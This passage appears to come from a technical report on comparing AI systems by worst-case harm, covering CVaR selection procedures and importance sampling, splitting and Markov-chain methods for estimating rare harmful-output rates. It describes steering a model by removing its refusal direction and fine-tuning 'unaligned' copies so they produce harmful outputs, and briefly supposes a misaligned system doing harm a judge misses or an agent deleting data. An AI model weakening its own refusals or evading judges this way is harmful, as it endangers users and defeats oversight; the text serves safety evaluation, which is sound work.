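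If the permitted distributions have no limit, U and therefore V are zero, for the same reason as with averages. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of an output with severity one billion would raise a rival's 99% CVaR by about 100, and a tester would need more than a billion outputs to rule it out.

Quantiles don't have this problem. If 0.5% of a rival's outputs score above 50, its 99% quantile can exceed 50 only if that share rises to 1%. That increase has a divergence of about 0.0015 per output, however severe the additional outputs are.

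For CVaR, Agrawal and colleagues require a known limit B on the average of |X|^(1+ε), for some ε above zero. They admit that a sample can't establish B, because two distributions can have very different moments even when the divergence between them is almost zero. They suggest estimating the moment from the data and adding a large margin, though they say the result could occasionally be inaccurate and lead to a poor allocation. The error guarantee could also fail, because its proof assumes that every system stays within the limit.

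The procedure itself is a version of Track-and-Stop that uses whole distributions of scores instead of failure rates. Before calculating the best split, the tester replaces each system's observed distribution with the nearest one that satisfies the limit. The procedure stops when the accumulated evidence against every rival reaches, for K systems and n outputs in total,

ln( (K − 1) / δ ) + 5 · ln(n + 1) + 2

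For four systems, an error probability of 5% and 4,000 outputs, this threshold is about 47.6. The threshold for quantiles is about 30, and Garivier and Kaufmann's threshold for failure counts is 13.1. If each output provides 0.00031 units of evidence, selecting by the 99.9% quantile would take more than 100,000 outputs from the worst system alone.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the average number of outputs matches the lower bound as δ approaches zero. The calculations get slower as the sample grows. Recalculating the split only at widely spaced times keeps the total computing time nearly proportional to the number of outputs, but increases that number by a constant factor.

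The main experiment has three systems with distributions from extreme value theory: a Pareto distribution, a Fisher-Tippett distribution and a mixture of two Fisher-Tippett distributions. Their CVaRs are −0.14, 0.97 and 1.55. Over 1,000 runs, the average number of outputs came close to the lower bound after an adjustment for the stopping threshold. The number of outputs also grew linearly with the number of systems and was sensitive to B.

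The experiment used CVaR at the 60% level, which averages the worst 40% of outputs. The lower bound at a 5% error probability is only about 80 outputs, about 32 of them in the tail. At the 99.9% level, getting that many tail outputs would require about 32,000 outputs in total. The experiment shows that the theory describes real sample sizes well when tail outputs are plentiful, but it did not test extreme levels.

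A company that cares about both everyday harm and the worst cases can use the same procedure to rank systems by a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. For the earlier systems A and B, B's 99% CVaR is 0.40 higher than A's and its mean is 0.006 lower, so B ranks as worse unless the mean gets more than about 67 times the weight of CVaR.

### What a maximum score repairs and hides

On a severity scale from 0 to 100, no score raised to the power 1 + ε can exceed 100^(1+ε), so the tester no longer has to guess B. The number of outputs needed is then finite but can still be large. A one-in-10,000 chance of an output that scores 100 can add up to 1 point to the 99% CVaR. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 outputs without such a score to rule out that chance with 95% confidence. For the 99.9% CVaR, a one-in-100,000 chance can add as much, and ruling it out takes about 300,000 outputs.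 Raising the maximum score to 1,000 would multiply both sample sizes by ten.

The cap also hides differences among the worst outcomes. If an output that could kill ten people and one that could kill a million both score 100, two systems can have the same CVaR even though the harm they could do differs by a factor of 100,000. The company should also report how many outputs reached the maximum and let reviewers describe each one. If the most severe outcomes need separate treatment, the company can define them as failures and compare the systems' failure rates.

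### Eliminating systems one by one

Prashanth and colleagues offer a simple fixed-budget procedure for CVaR that adapts successive rejects, an algorithm for finding the option with the best average. With K systems, it runs K − 1 phases, each of which tests all remaining systems equally and then drops one. Prashanth and colleagues want the system with the lowest CVaR, so they drop the one with the highest estimate. A tester looking for the worst system drops the one with the lowest estimate instead.

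For four systems and 4,000 outputs, the schedule is as follows:

| Phase | Systems tested | Total outputs per system by the end | Expected outputs beyond the 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 631 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 842 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,262 | 1.3 |

At the 99.9% level, the tester would permanently drop a system after seeing, on average, less than one output from its tail. The worst system has a 53% chance of producing no tail outputs in the first phase. The estimator is also undefined at this level because the tail contains less than one output. At the 99% level, each system produces about six tail outputs before the first elimination.

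The error probability is at most

4K(K − 1) · e^( −(n − K)(1 − α)G / (H · c) )

where H measures how close the CVaRs are, c is about 1.58 for four systems, and G is a constant that depends on the distributions. As with the variance of the sample CVaR, the tail share 1 − α multiplies the number of trials. With four systems, the factor in front is 48, so the bound says nothing until the exponent is below about −3.9. Prashanth and colleagues give no value for G, so a tester can't use the bound to plan a budget.

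### Heavy tails and the allocation of trials

The methods that divide trials by average severity rely on the error falling exponentially as the budget grows. Broadie, Han and Zeevi (2007), in *Implications of Heavy Tails on Simulation-Based Ordinal Optimization*, show that this fails for heavy-tailed scores. If the probability of a score above x falls like x^(−ν), the chance of selecting the wrong system by its average shrinks roughly as

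n^(−(ν − 1))

where ν belongs to the system with the heaviest tail. One enormous score can lift a system's average past that of any rival, and the chance of getting such a score among n outputs falls only at this rate. When ν is 3, doubling the budget cuts a 1% error to about 0.25%. With light tails, it would cut it to about 0.01%.

The rate at which the error falls doesn't depend on how the tester divides the trials, as long as every system gets a fixed positive share. Broadie and colleagues simulated two systems with heavy-tailed t-distributions, and the error eventually fell at the same rate under all five splits they tried, from 10:90 to 90:10. A better split can reduce the error by a constant factor, but finding it requires detailed knowledge of the tails.

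OCBA did badly in Broadie and colleagues' heavy-tailed experiments. With five systems, its error fell at a different rate when it used estimated averages than when it used the true ones, and a longer first stage made little difference. They conclude that OCBA is not well suited to heavy tails. Even with normal or exponential scores, it did worse than an equal split when the first stage had only 10 trials per system, although it did better with 30. An alternative that gives most of the trials to the system with the heaviest tail worked, but it requires knowing which system that is and was also sensitive to the length of the first stage.

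Selection by quantile keeps the exponential rate, because a quantile doesn't depend on how large the highest scores are. Shin and colleagues confirmed this with t-distributions so heavy-tailed that they have no mean. The sample CVaR is an average of the highest scores, so it is as sensitive to one enormous score as the mean is.

Prashanth and colleagues restore the exponential rate for CVaR by ignoring scores above a limit that rises during the test. The i-th output counts only if its score is at most

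( u · i / ln(1/δ) )^(1/p)

where u is a known limit on the average of |X|^p and p is more than 1 and at most 2. With u = 100, p = 2 and δ = 5%, an output that scores 100 counts if it comes 300th or later, but not if it comes earlier. This protects the estimate from a single early outlier. A company looking for catastrophes should be wary of it, since the outputs it discards are the ones the test is meant to find.

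On a 0-to-100 scale, the error eventually falls exponentially, but one output can still dominate a test of ordinary length. If the company grades 1,000 outputs of each configuration in the earlier example, the 99% CVaR is an average of ten scores. With normal scores, it is about 41 for D and 47 for C. A single output of D that scored 100 would raise D's figure to about the same level as C's, and the company could not tell from ten scores whether that output was a fluke or the first sign of a heavy tail.

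## Estimating a rare failure rate by importance sampling

If a system produces catastrophic outputs about once in 100,000 trials, measuring that rate to within 10% takes about 10 million ordinary trials. Importance sampling can reach the same precision with far fewer. The tester draws outputs from a proposal, an altered version of the system that fails more often, and reweights them to correct for the alteration.

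### The estimator

Let P(x) be the probability that the original system produces output x, and Q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let F(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The tester draws N outputs from the proposal and calculates

estimate = (1/N) · sum of w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

If the proposal makes a certain failure 500 times as likely, that failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The expected value of each term is

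sum over x of Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · F(x) = sum over x of P(x) · F(x) = p

where p is the true failure rate. Q cancels, so the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. The only condition is that Q(x) must be above zero for every failure the original system can produce. Otherwise some failures drop out of the sum, and the estimate settles on a number that is too low, however many outputs the tester draws.

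The ideal proposal is

Q*(x) = P(x) · F(x) / p

The ideal proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as the original system. Every weight then equals p, so a single output would give the exact failure rate. But nobody can build this proposal without already knowing p. To sample from it one token at a time, the tester would need to know, for each possible beginning of an answer, the probability that the answer will end in a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that before the first token, this probability is p itself. Calculating it by summing over all possible endings is infeasible, since even the small model GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of ten tokens.

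### A good proposal and a bad one

Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 outputs and can fail in two ways. A tester considers two proposal distributions, each of which produces failures half the time.

| Output | Original probability | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0.5 | 1.998 |
| Failure by route 1 | 0.0004 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.4999 | 0.0008 |
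| Failure by route 2 | 0.0006 | 0.3 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 6 |

With the balanced proposal, about 50 of 100 outputs are failures. Each failure has an importance weight of 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, with a relative standard error of 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 outputs to reach the same precision.

The lopsided proposal also produces about 50 failures in 100 outputs, but there is a 99% chance that all of them come from route 1. The estimate is then about 0.0004, less than half the true rate. In the other 1% of tests, usually one failure comes from route 2 and pushes the estimate to about 0.06, sixty times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased because the two cases average out to the true rate of 0.001, but a single run will almost certainly give a wrong answer.

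Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that explain the difference. If the proposal fails at rate r, the variance of the estimate is

(p² / N) · [ (1 − r) / r + D / r ]

The first part is large if the proposal rarely fails. In the second, D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the proposal distorts the mix of failures. To compute D, we square each kind of failure's share of the original system's failures, divide by its share of the proposal's failures, add up the results and subtract one. The bracket is 1 for the balanced proposal, 999 for plain sampling and about 3,600 for the lopsided proposal, so a proposal that fails in half its outputs can still be worse than plain sampling.

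Distortion is hard to avoid in language models because the weight of an output is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithm of this ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 weighted outputs are equivalent to about 370 equally weighted ones. If the standard deviation per token is 0.3 instead, about 8,000 weighted outputs are equivalent to one equally weighted output.

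### Tuning a proposal with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method searches a family of possible proposals for the one closest to the ideal, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The tester draws pilot outputs from a rough proposal and looks for the Q that maximises

sum over pilot outputs of w(xᵢ) · F(xᵢ) · ln Q(xᵢ)

This means finding the settings that make the weighted pilot failures most probable. The unknown rate p only rescales the sum, so it doesn't affect the choice.

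In the example above, suppose the rough proposal fails by route 1 in 8% of outputs and by route 2 in 2%. A pilot of 1,000 outputs then contains about 80 failures by route 1, each with a weight of 0.005, and 20 by route 2, each with a weight of 0.03. The weighted totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so the method leads the tester towards a proposal whose failures split 40:60, the same split as the original system's. Without the weights, the tester would copy the rough proposal's 80:20 split and make failures by route 2 too rare.

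If the pilot contains no failures, the sum is zero for every proposal, so the method cannot choose between them. With graded severity scores, the tester can start with a lower threshold, tune the proposal to produce scores above it, and then raise the threshold in steps.

The method works best when there are only a few parameters to tune. Yang and colleagues tried several versions on language models, with thousands of parameters to tune. The properly weighted version either failed to make the target event common enough or concentrated on a few of the ways it can occur.

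### Splitting

Splitting leaves the system as it is and reaches a failure through a chain of less rare events. If a failure requires passing levels 1 to K in order, its probability is

P(level 1) · P(level 2, given level 1) · … · P(level K, given level K − 1)

Suppose there are six levels and each run has a 1 in 10 chance of reaching the next one, so the failure rate is one in a million. The tester starts 1,000 runs, stops those that don't reach the first level, copies the roughly 100 survivors until there are 1,000 again, and repeats the process for the next level. Each stage adds 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the relative variance, so after six stages the relative error is about 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy. These figures are a best case, because copies of the same run share a history and may all behave alike.

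*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to text. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at checkpoints to sort the unfinished answers into groups. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations and adjusts their weights to compensate. Suppose 90 of 100 unfinished answers look harmless and 10 have begun to comply with a harmful request. After the checkpoint, there are 50 of each. Each harmless-looking answer has a weight of 0.9/50 = 0.018, and each compliant one has a weight of 0.1/50 = 0.002. If five of the compliant answers and none of the others end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.002 = 1%.

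Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but poor groups make it noisy. They group early fragments of answers by the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, because a judge's score provides little information about an answer that has barely begun. They switch to the judge's score for later fragments.

Splitting also lets a tester reuse the results if the definition of a failure becomes broader, because all the text comes from the original model. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, lowering the failure threshold raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. The versions of splitting that used activations estimated the new rate to within a few percent from the old outputs, while two methods whose proposals were built for the narrower definition gave estimates about 60% too low.

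### Rare inputs to small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early study of the problem in transformers, the standard design for language models. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers, whereas large models have dozens. They estimated the probability that a model would rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. The models always chose their top-ranked token, so all the randomness came from the input. They defined eight input distributions by formula, such as random Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

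They estimated the true probabilities from 4.3 billion random inputs per model and distribution, and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to see most of these events even once. They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searched for inputs that lead to the target token. One version used the model's gradients to make helpful tokens more likely at each position separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations that work only together.
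- Activation extrapolation didn't need to find any such input. It recorded the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined the parts from different inputs. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate was the share that would produce the target token.

Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than extrapolation, which was more accurate than a simple normal approximation. The version that treated positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that interactions between tokens matter more as models grow.

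The comparison makes every method look somewhat more accurate than it would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each estimate before scoring it, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. A tester facing an unknown failure rate doesn't have those probabilities. The reference values are also rough for the rarest tokens, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

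Wu and Hilton still consider extrapolation promising because importance sampling works only if the search finds failures. If a model scrambled its input like a cryptographic hash, that search would almost certainly fail, but the probability of any given output would be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. They also acknowledge that real failures involve long outputs or actions in the world, not single tokens that a filter could block.

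### A steered model as the proposal

Angell and colleagues estimate query risk, so the input is fixed and all the randomness comes from the output.

Their proposal distribution is a steered copy of the model. They compare the model's average activations on harmful and ordinary requests to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs but also moves the copy further from the original model, so the importance weights vary more.

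Angell and colleagues use two techniques to keep the copy close to the original:

- Mixing takes the probabilities for each token partly from the steered copy and partly from the original model. If the original's share is α, no token can contribute a ratio above 1/α.
- Switching uses the steered copy only for the first few tokens and lets the original model write the rest. Every later ratio is exactly 1.

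Together they limit how large a weight can be. If α is one half and the switch comes after five tokens, no weight can exceed 2⁵ = 32. With a switch after 50 tokens, the limit is about 10¹⁵, which is too high to be useful in practice.

The cross-entropy method then has only three settings to choose: the strength of the steering, the mixing share and the switching point. Using 10% of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues drew pilot outputs with random settings and picked the best combination from a grid. They applied this combination to all the requests, drawing 1,000 weighted outputs for each, and compared the results with those from 10,000 plain outputs per request. For every model, the selected strength gave a smaller error than the other strengths they tried.

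A company needs the failure rate over all its queries. It can estimate this rate by drawing queries from the stated distribution and averaging their estimated risks, but the number of queries limits the precision. If 1% of queries account for nearly all the risk, a sample of 300 contains about three of them, and the average is about as uncertain as a count of three failures. With a budget of 300,000 outputs, drawing 10 outputs for each of 30,000 queries is much better than drawing 1,000 for each of 300.

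### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and that 500 weighted outputs are enough to estimate a query risk of about 1 in 10,000. They found similar savings for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) on harmless queries. They tested two models on 20 leading questions for each behaviour, and another language model judged the answers. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

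The savings are measured in the number of outputs and don't account for the extra computing time. Each weighted output needs token probabilities from both the steered copy and the original model, and building and tuning the proposal takes further work. The tester still avoids most of the judging, which matters if people review the outputs.

The evidence for the method is weakest for very rare failures, where it would be most useful. If plain sampling finds one harmful output in 10,000 for a query, the exact 95% interval for that query's risk runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so plain sampling can hardly confirm or refute a weighted estimate near 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out queries for which plain sampling found no harmful output. A query with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 therefore had only about a 10% chance of being included in the comparison, and if it was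 included, its plain-sampling estimate was at least ten times too high.

Some of their estimates are far too low to check by plain sampling. One query has an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion. This could be correct, but the estimate would also be this low if the proposal produced only failures that the original model would almost never write and missed the more natural ones.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with their own on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They estimated how often the model produces a toxic story, using 14,336 outputs per run. The table below gives the estimates and spreads per 100,000 outputs. For plain sampling, the spread and the share of runs with no toxic story are calculated from the reference rate.

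| Method | Average estimate | Spread between runs | Runs with no toxic story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 (reference) | 2.9 | 84% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Splitting by judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 6% |
| Splitting by activations, then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

The best version of splitting needed about half as many outputs as plain sampling for the same accuracy. Angell and colleagues' method needed about 1.6 times as many as plain sampling, although it nearly always produced some toxic stories. The averages don't show which method is better, because the reference rate comes from only 13 toxic stories in about a million outputs.

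This test doesn't refute the 10- to 20-fold saving. Liu and colleagues also compared the methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, and in two of the three categories they tabulate, Angell and colleagues' proposal gave harmful answers less often than the original model did. The proposal is a steered copy meant to fail more often than the original, so its settings may have suited these requests badly. Any tester who tunes one proposal on a few queries and applies it to all of them runs the same risk.

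### Where the method does not yet reach

Steering requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a company that rents a model through an online interface can't do it. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposals that need only the model's token probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of an answer.

They also warn that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system might do harm that a judge doesn't recognise. Importance sampling can't correct for these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would call the original model's outputs harmful.

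Angell and colleagues tested the estimator only on single queries to models that answer without intermediate reasoning. They also give untested formulas that in principle extend it to reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight would cover both the reasoning and the answer. For a conversation, the tester would simulate the user and multiply the weights from all the model's turns. With either extension, the product would contain thousands of ratios rather than hundreds, so the weights could vary enormously unless the proposal switches back to the original model early. For configuration C, the original and the proposal would also have to encounter the same tools and web pages with the same probabilities.

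### Markov chains instead of a proposal model

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, don't build a second model. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes a long series of small random changes to an output. If s(x) is a score for output x, the chain samples from the tilted distribution

P_b(x) ∝ P(x) · e^(b · s(x))

where a larger bias b favours higher scores. At each step, the method cuts the current output at a random point and has the original model write a new ending. If the score rises, the new output replaces the old one. If it falls by d, the new output replaces the old one with probability e^(−bd). For outputs of fixed length, the model's own probabilities cancel out of this rule, so the tester doesn't need them. A final calculation combines the chains at different values of b and reweights their outputs to recover the original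 distribution.

Dorman and colleagues therefore argue that outsiders could study a closed model through its ordinary interface, provided the interface lets them write the start of an answer for the model to continue. They would also need to make a great many calls.

Dorman and colleagues tried the method on TinyStories-8M, with one prompt and completions of 100 tokens, and looked for stories that were unusually hard to read. Each method generated about 400 million tokens, and the chains reached scores far rarer than any in 4.2 million plain completions. Some of the hardest completions just repeated the same syllable dozens of times. The researchers discarded the start of each chain, dropped chains that hadn't settled, and calculated intervals by resampling whole chains. Doubling the length of the chains still changed some of the rarest estimates by nearly their full size, so those estimates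 give only the order of magnitude.

The chain needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. A yes-or-no label is zero almost everywhere, and Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smoother substitute. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities and found it accurate for moderately rare ones. When the probability was below about 1 in 100,000, the method never produced the event, although it was given 1.38 times as much computation as their own method.

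### Training a proposal for rarer failures

Yang and colleagues' own method, iterative unalignment, trains the proposal by making small changes to the original model's weights. It doesn't need any examples of the failure. Instead, the tester chooses a surrogate, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. Training raises the surrogate and penalises the proposal for departing from the original model, with a heavier penalty when the importance weights become too uneven.

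The method was tested on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a particular token, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million in 50-token outputs from GPT-2, the method needed about 1,100 outputs to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. Including training, it used about 1/950 as much computing as plain sampling.

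For more common events, training takes more computing than it saves. When Yang and colleagues looked for three tokens in a set order, the method needed as much computing as plain sampling at a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30,000. For an event with a probability of 0.26%, it needed about 60 times as much.

Yang and colleagues developed the method with autonomous agents in mind, but none of their tests involves an agent. The surrogates in those tests were easy to choose because a token's probability shows how close the model is to producing it. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data, they suggest using a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, as the surrogate. This surrogate can be too broad, which wastes samples, but it must cover every important route to the failure because the penalty can't restore a missing route.

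Testers could also use the method that produced the true probabilities. For each plain output, add up the probabilities that the model gave to the target token at every step until the token first appeared. On average, this sum equals the probability of the event, and every output contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. If an agent can't do serious damage without a command that always begins with the same rare token, this calculation gives an upper limit on its failure rate without a proposal distribution.

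### Checking the weights

A tester who doesn't know the true rate has to judge an estimate by its weights. The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, calculated over the failures:

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the ESS is the number of failures. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1. The relative standard error of the estimate is about

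√( 1/ESS − 1/N )

so the ESS does the same job as the failure count in plain sampling.

The tester should also report the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weight. If one output contributes a share s, the ESS is at most 1/s². An output that contributes half the estimate therefore limits the ESS to 4, however many failures the tester finds. Someone should read that output before anyone relies on the estimate.

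Neither diagnostic can reveal failures that the proposal didn't produce. In a test of 100 outputs, the earlier lopsided proposal gives one of two typical results:

| | No failure by route 2 | One failure by route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this result | 99% | 1% |
| Estimate (true rate 0.001) | 0.0004 | 0.06 |
| Effective sample size | 50 | 1.01 |
| Largest weight's share | 2% | 99% |

The first estimate is 15 standard errors below the true rate, even though its calculated standard error is only 10%. The diagnostics reveal the problem only in the rare test that happens to include the missing route. Yang and colleagues make the same point about their own method and use the ESS only as rough feedback during training.

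The effective sample size (ESS) can greatly understate an estimate's error. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with toxic stories, Angell and colleagues' method had an ESS of 747, which suggests an error of about 4%, but its estimates varied between runs by more than 200% of their average. Repeating the whole estimate several times, preferably with differently built proposals, is therefore a better check than a single ESS. Even this check can fail if all the proposals miss the same route to failure.

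To check importance sampling independently, the tester can pick queries, or a milder definition of failure, for which at least 1 in 1,000 outputs fails, and compare the weighted estimates with exact intervals from plain counts. Even if they agree, importance sampling may not work for rarer failures, but if they disagree, the tester has good reason not to use it for them.

Plain outputs can also reveal a route that the proposal missed. If the weighted estimate is one in a million and 10,000 plain outputs contain a failure, the estimate is probably too low, since there would be only a 1% chance of seeing a failure if it were correct. The tester can then calculate P(x)/Q(x) for that output, and for any failure that red-teamers or users have found with the same query. In the lopsided example, a failure by route 2 would have a weight of 6, compared with 0.0008 for all the others, which would show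 that the proposal had missed route 2.

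## Using importance sampling to compare systems

The same importance sampling method can work well for one system and badly for another. The precision of the company's estimate for each configuration therefore depends on the quality of that configuration's proposal as well as the number of trials. The tester has to measure this precision during the test and divide the trials among the configurations accordingly.

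### From single estimates to a ranking

Each trial contributes its importance weight if the output is a failure and zero if it isn't. The standard deviation s of these numbers replaces σ in the OCBA formulas. With only two systems, the rule reduces to

N₁ / N₂ = s₁ / s₂

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw pilot outputs for every system from a rough proposal, such as a mixture of steering strengths.
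2. Tune a proposal for each system on its own pilot failures, then fix it.
3. Draw a first batch from each tuned proposal and calculate the estimated failure rate and s.
4. Put these into the rule and allocate the next batch, but give every system at least half of an equal share.
5. Update the estimates and repeat.
6. Stop when the budget runs out, or when the leader's estimate exceeds every rival's by a set number of standard errors.

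A pilot of plain outputs would be almost useless for tuning, because if a system fails once in 10,000 trials, 1,000 plain outputs have a 90% chance of containing no failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that learning a proposal for importance sampling takes many examples of failures, which other search methods, such as reinforcement learning, can supply.

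The minimum share in the fourth step prevents freezing. Even a system with observed failures can freeze here, because s comes out far too low if those failures all have small weights.

Garivier and Kaufmann's stopping threshold for failure counts doesn't apply to weighted trials, because a weighted trial can take many values instead of two. When comparing two systems, a simple substitute is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and divide the permitted error probability among them. With four looks and a 5% error probability, each look gets 1.25%, so the lead has to exceed 2.24 standard errors instead of the 1.645 for a single look. This still assumes the estimates are roughly normal, which they aren't if a few large weights dominate.

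The tester must also decide how many outputs to draw for each query. Ko and Byon (2022), in *Optimal budget allocation for stochastic simulation with importance sampling*, studied the same choice for wind turbines, where each input is a wind condition and repeated simulations of one condition give different loads. They prove that, for a fixed number of simulation runs, using more inputs lowers the variance in theory. But the optimal numbers of runs per input are fractions, and rounding them loses part of the benefit. Ko and Byon propose an estimator with exactly one run per input, which has a lower variance than the rounded version and did consistently well in their experiments. They assume that drawing an input takes almost no computation compared with running the simulation, which also holds for drawing queries from a company's logs.

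A tester can apply importance sampling to the queries too. Suppose 1% of logged queries concern weapons and the tester draws half of all trials from them. Each weapons query then has a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and every other query has a weight of 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. If 90% of failures come from weapons queries, this sampling cuts the variance per trial by a factor of 4.6. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and the company can use the same mix of queries for every configuration.

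### Two proposals of unequal quality

Suppose System 1 has a true failure rate of 0.0002 and System 2 a rate of 0.0001. Compared with plain sampling, System 1's proposal cuts the variance per trial 20-fold and System 2's cuts it 2-fold. If the tester divides the trials in the ratio s₁ to s₂, the true difference equals the one-sided 5% threshold when the total number of trials is

T = 1.645² · (s₁ + s₂)² / (p₁ − p₂)²

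For plain sampling, the variance s² of one trial is almost exactly the failure rate.

| | Plain sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Variance per trial, System 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 |
| Variance per trial, System 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Trials of System 1 | 92,400 | 8,760 |
| Trials of System 2 | 65,300 | 19,580 |
| Total | about 158,000 | about 28,000 |

Importance sampling cuts the number of trials by a factor of 5.6, which is much closer to the 2-fold gain of the poorer proposal than to the 20-fold gain of the better one. System 2 now causes most of the noise in the comparison and gets 69% of the trials, compared with 41% under plain sampling. Even a zero-variance proposal for System 1 would leave 13,500 trials to run on System 2. If both proposals cut the variance 20-fold, the total would be 7,900 trials.

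Further tuning should therefore go to the poorer proposal. Doubling System 2's gain from 2-fold to 4-fold lowers the total from 28,000 to 18,000, whereas doubling System 1's from 20-fold to 40-fold lowers it only to 23,000.

Like the earlier plain counts, these totals give only a 50% chance of a significant result. To raise that chance to 90%, the tester needs about 90,000 weighted trials or 500,000 plain ones.

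The smaller total is also optimistic because the tester would have to know s₁ and s₂ to achieve it. With 19,580 trials, System 2's estimate is only as precise as a count of about four failures, and a standard deviation calculated from so little information can be badly wrong. An equal split avoids relying on that standard deviation and takes about 32,500 trials, 15% more than the best split. For two systems, the extra trials are reasonable unless the estimated standard deviations differ by a factor of three or more.

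### What the proposals cost

A weighted output usually costs more than a plain one. Suppose it costs twice as much, including judging. System 2's proposal then halves the variance and doubles the cost, so it achieves nothing. Suppose also that tuning each proposal costs as much as 10,000 plain outputs. In units of one plain output, the costs are:

| Plan | Sampling | Tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
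| Plain sampling for both systems | 158,000 | 0 | 158,000 |
| Tuned proposals for both | 57,000 | 20,000 | 77,000 |
| Tuned proposal for System 1, plain sampling for System 2 | 57,000 | 10,000 | 67,000 |

The mixed plan is the cheapest, and the saving is now 2.4-fold instead of 5.6-fold. It also removes the risk that the proposal for System 2 misses some of System 2's failures. If the main expense is having people review every output, a weighted output costs hardly more than a plain one, and tuned proposals for both systems become worthwhile again.

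The company should do this calculation after the pilot, when it has a first estimate of each proposal's gain. It can then use importance sampling only for the configurations where the method is worthwhile.

### How a missed failure reverses the ranking

The earlier lopsided proposal usually gave an estimate that was too low but looked precise. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that this also happens for a system that fails when a random quantity X rises above γ or falls below −kγ, if the proposal covers only the region above γ. The error is especially large if k is below 1, because the proposal then misses the more likely region.

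For instance, let X have a standard normal distribution and let the system fail above 4 or below −3.6. The true failure rate is about 191 per million. A proposal centred on 4 almost never produces a draw below −3.6, so its estimate settles near 32 per million. After 10,000 draws, the calculated standard error is only about 2% of that estimate. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that this mistake can leave no sign in the results.

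In a comparison, the mistake can put the systems in the wrong order. Suppose the true rates of Systems 1 and 2 are unchanged, but System 1 fails in two ways. It gives harmful instructions in 50 outputs per million and issues a destructive command in 150. System 2 fails only by giving harmful instructions. Both proposals produce harmful instructions in half of their outputs, with equal weights, and almost never produce a destructive command. The tester draws 2,000 outputs from each proposal.

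| Per million outputs | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 200 | 100 |
| Failures that the proposal can find | 50 | 100 |
| Typical estimate | 50 | 100 |
| Calculated standard error | 1.1 | 2.2 |

System 2 appears twice as risky as System 1, with a gap of 20 standard errors, but the reverse is true. Drawing 8,000 outputs from each would widen the gap to 40 standard errors. The allocation rule makes the problem worse by giving System 1 only a third of the next trials, because its standard deviation looks half as large as System 2's.

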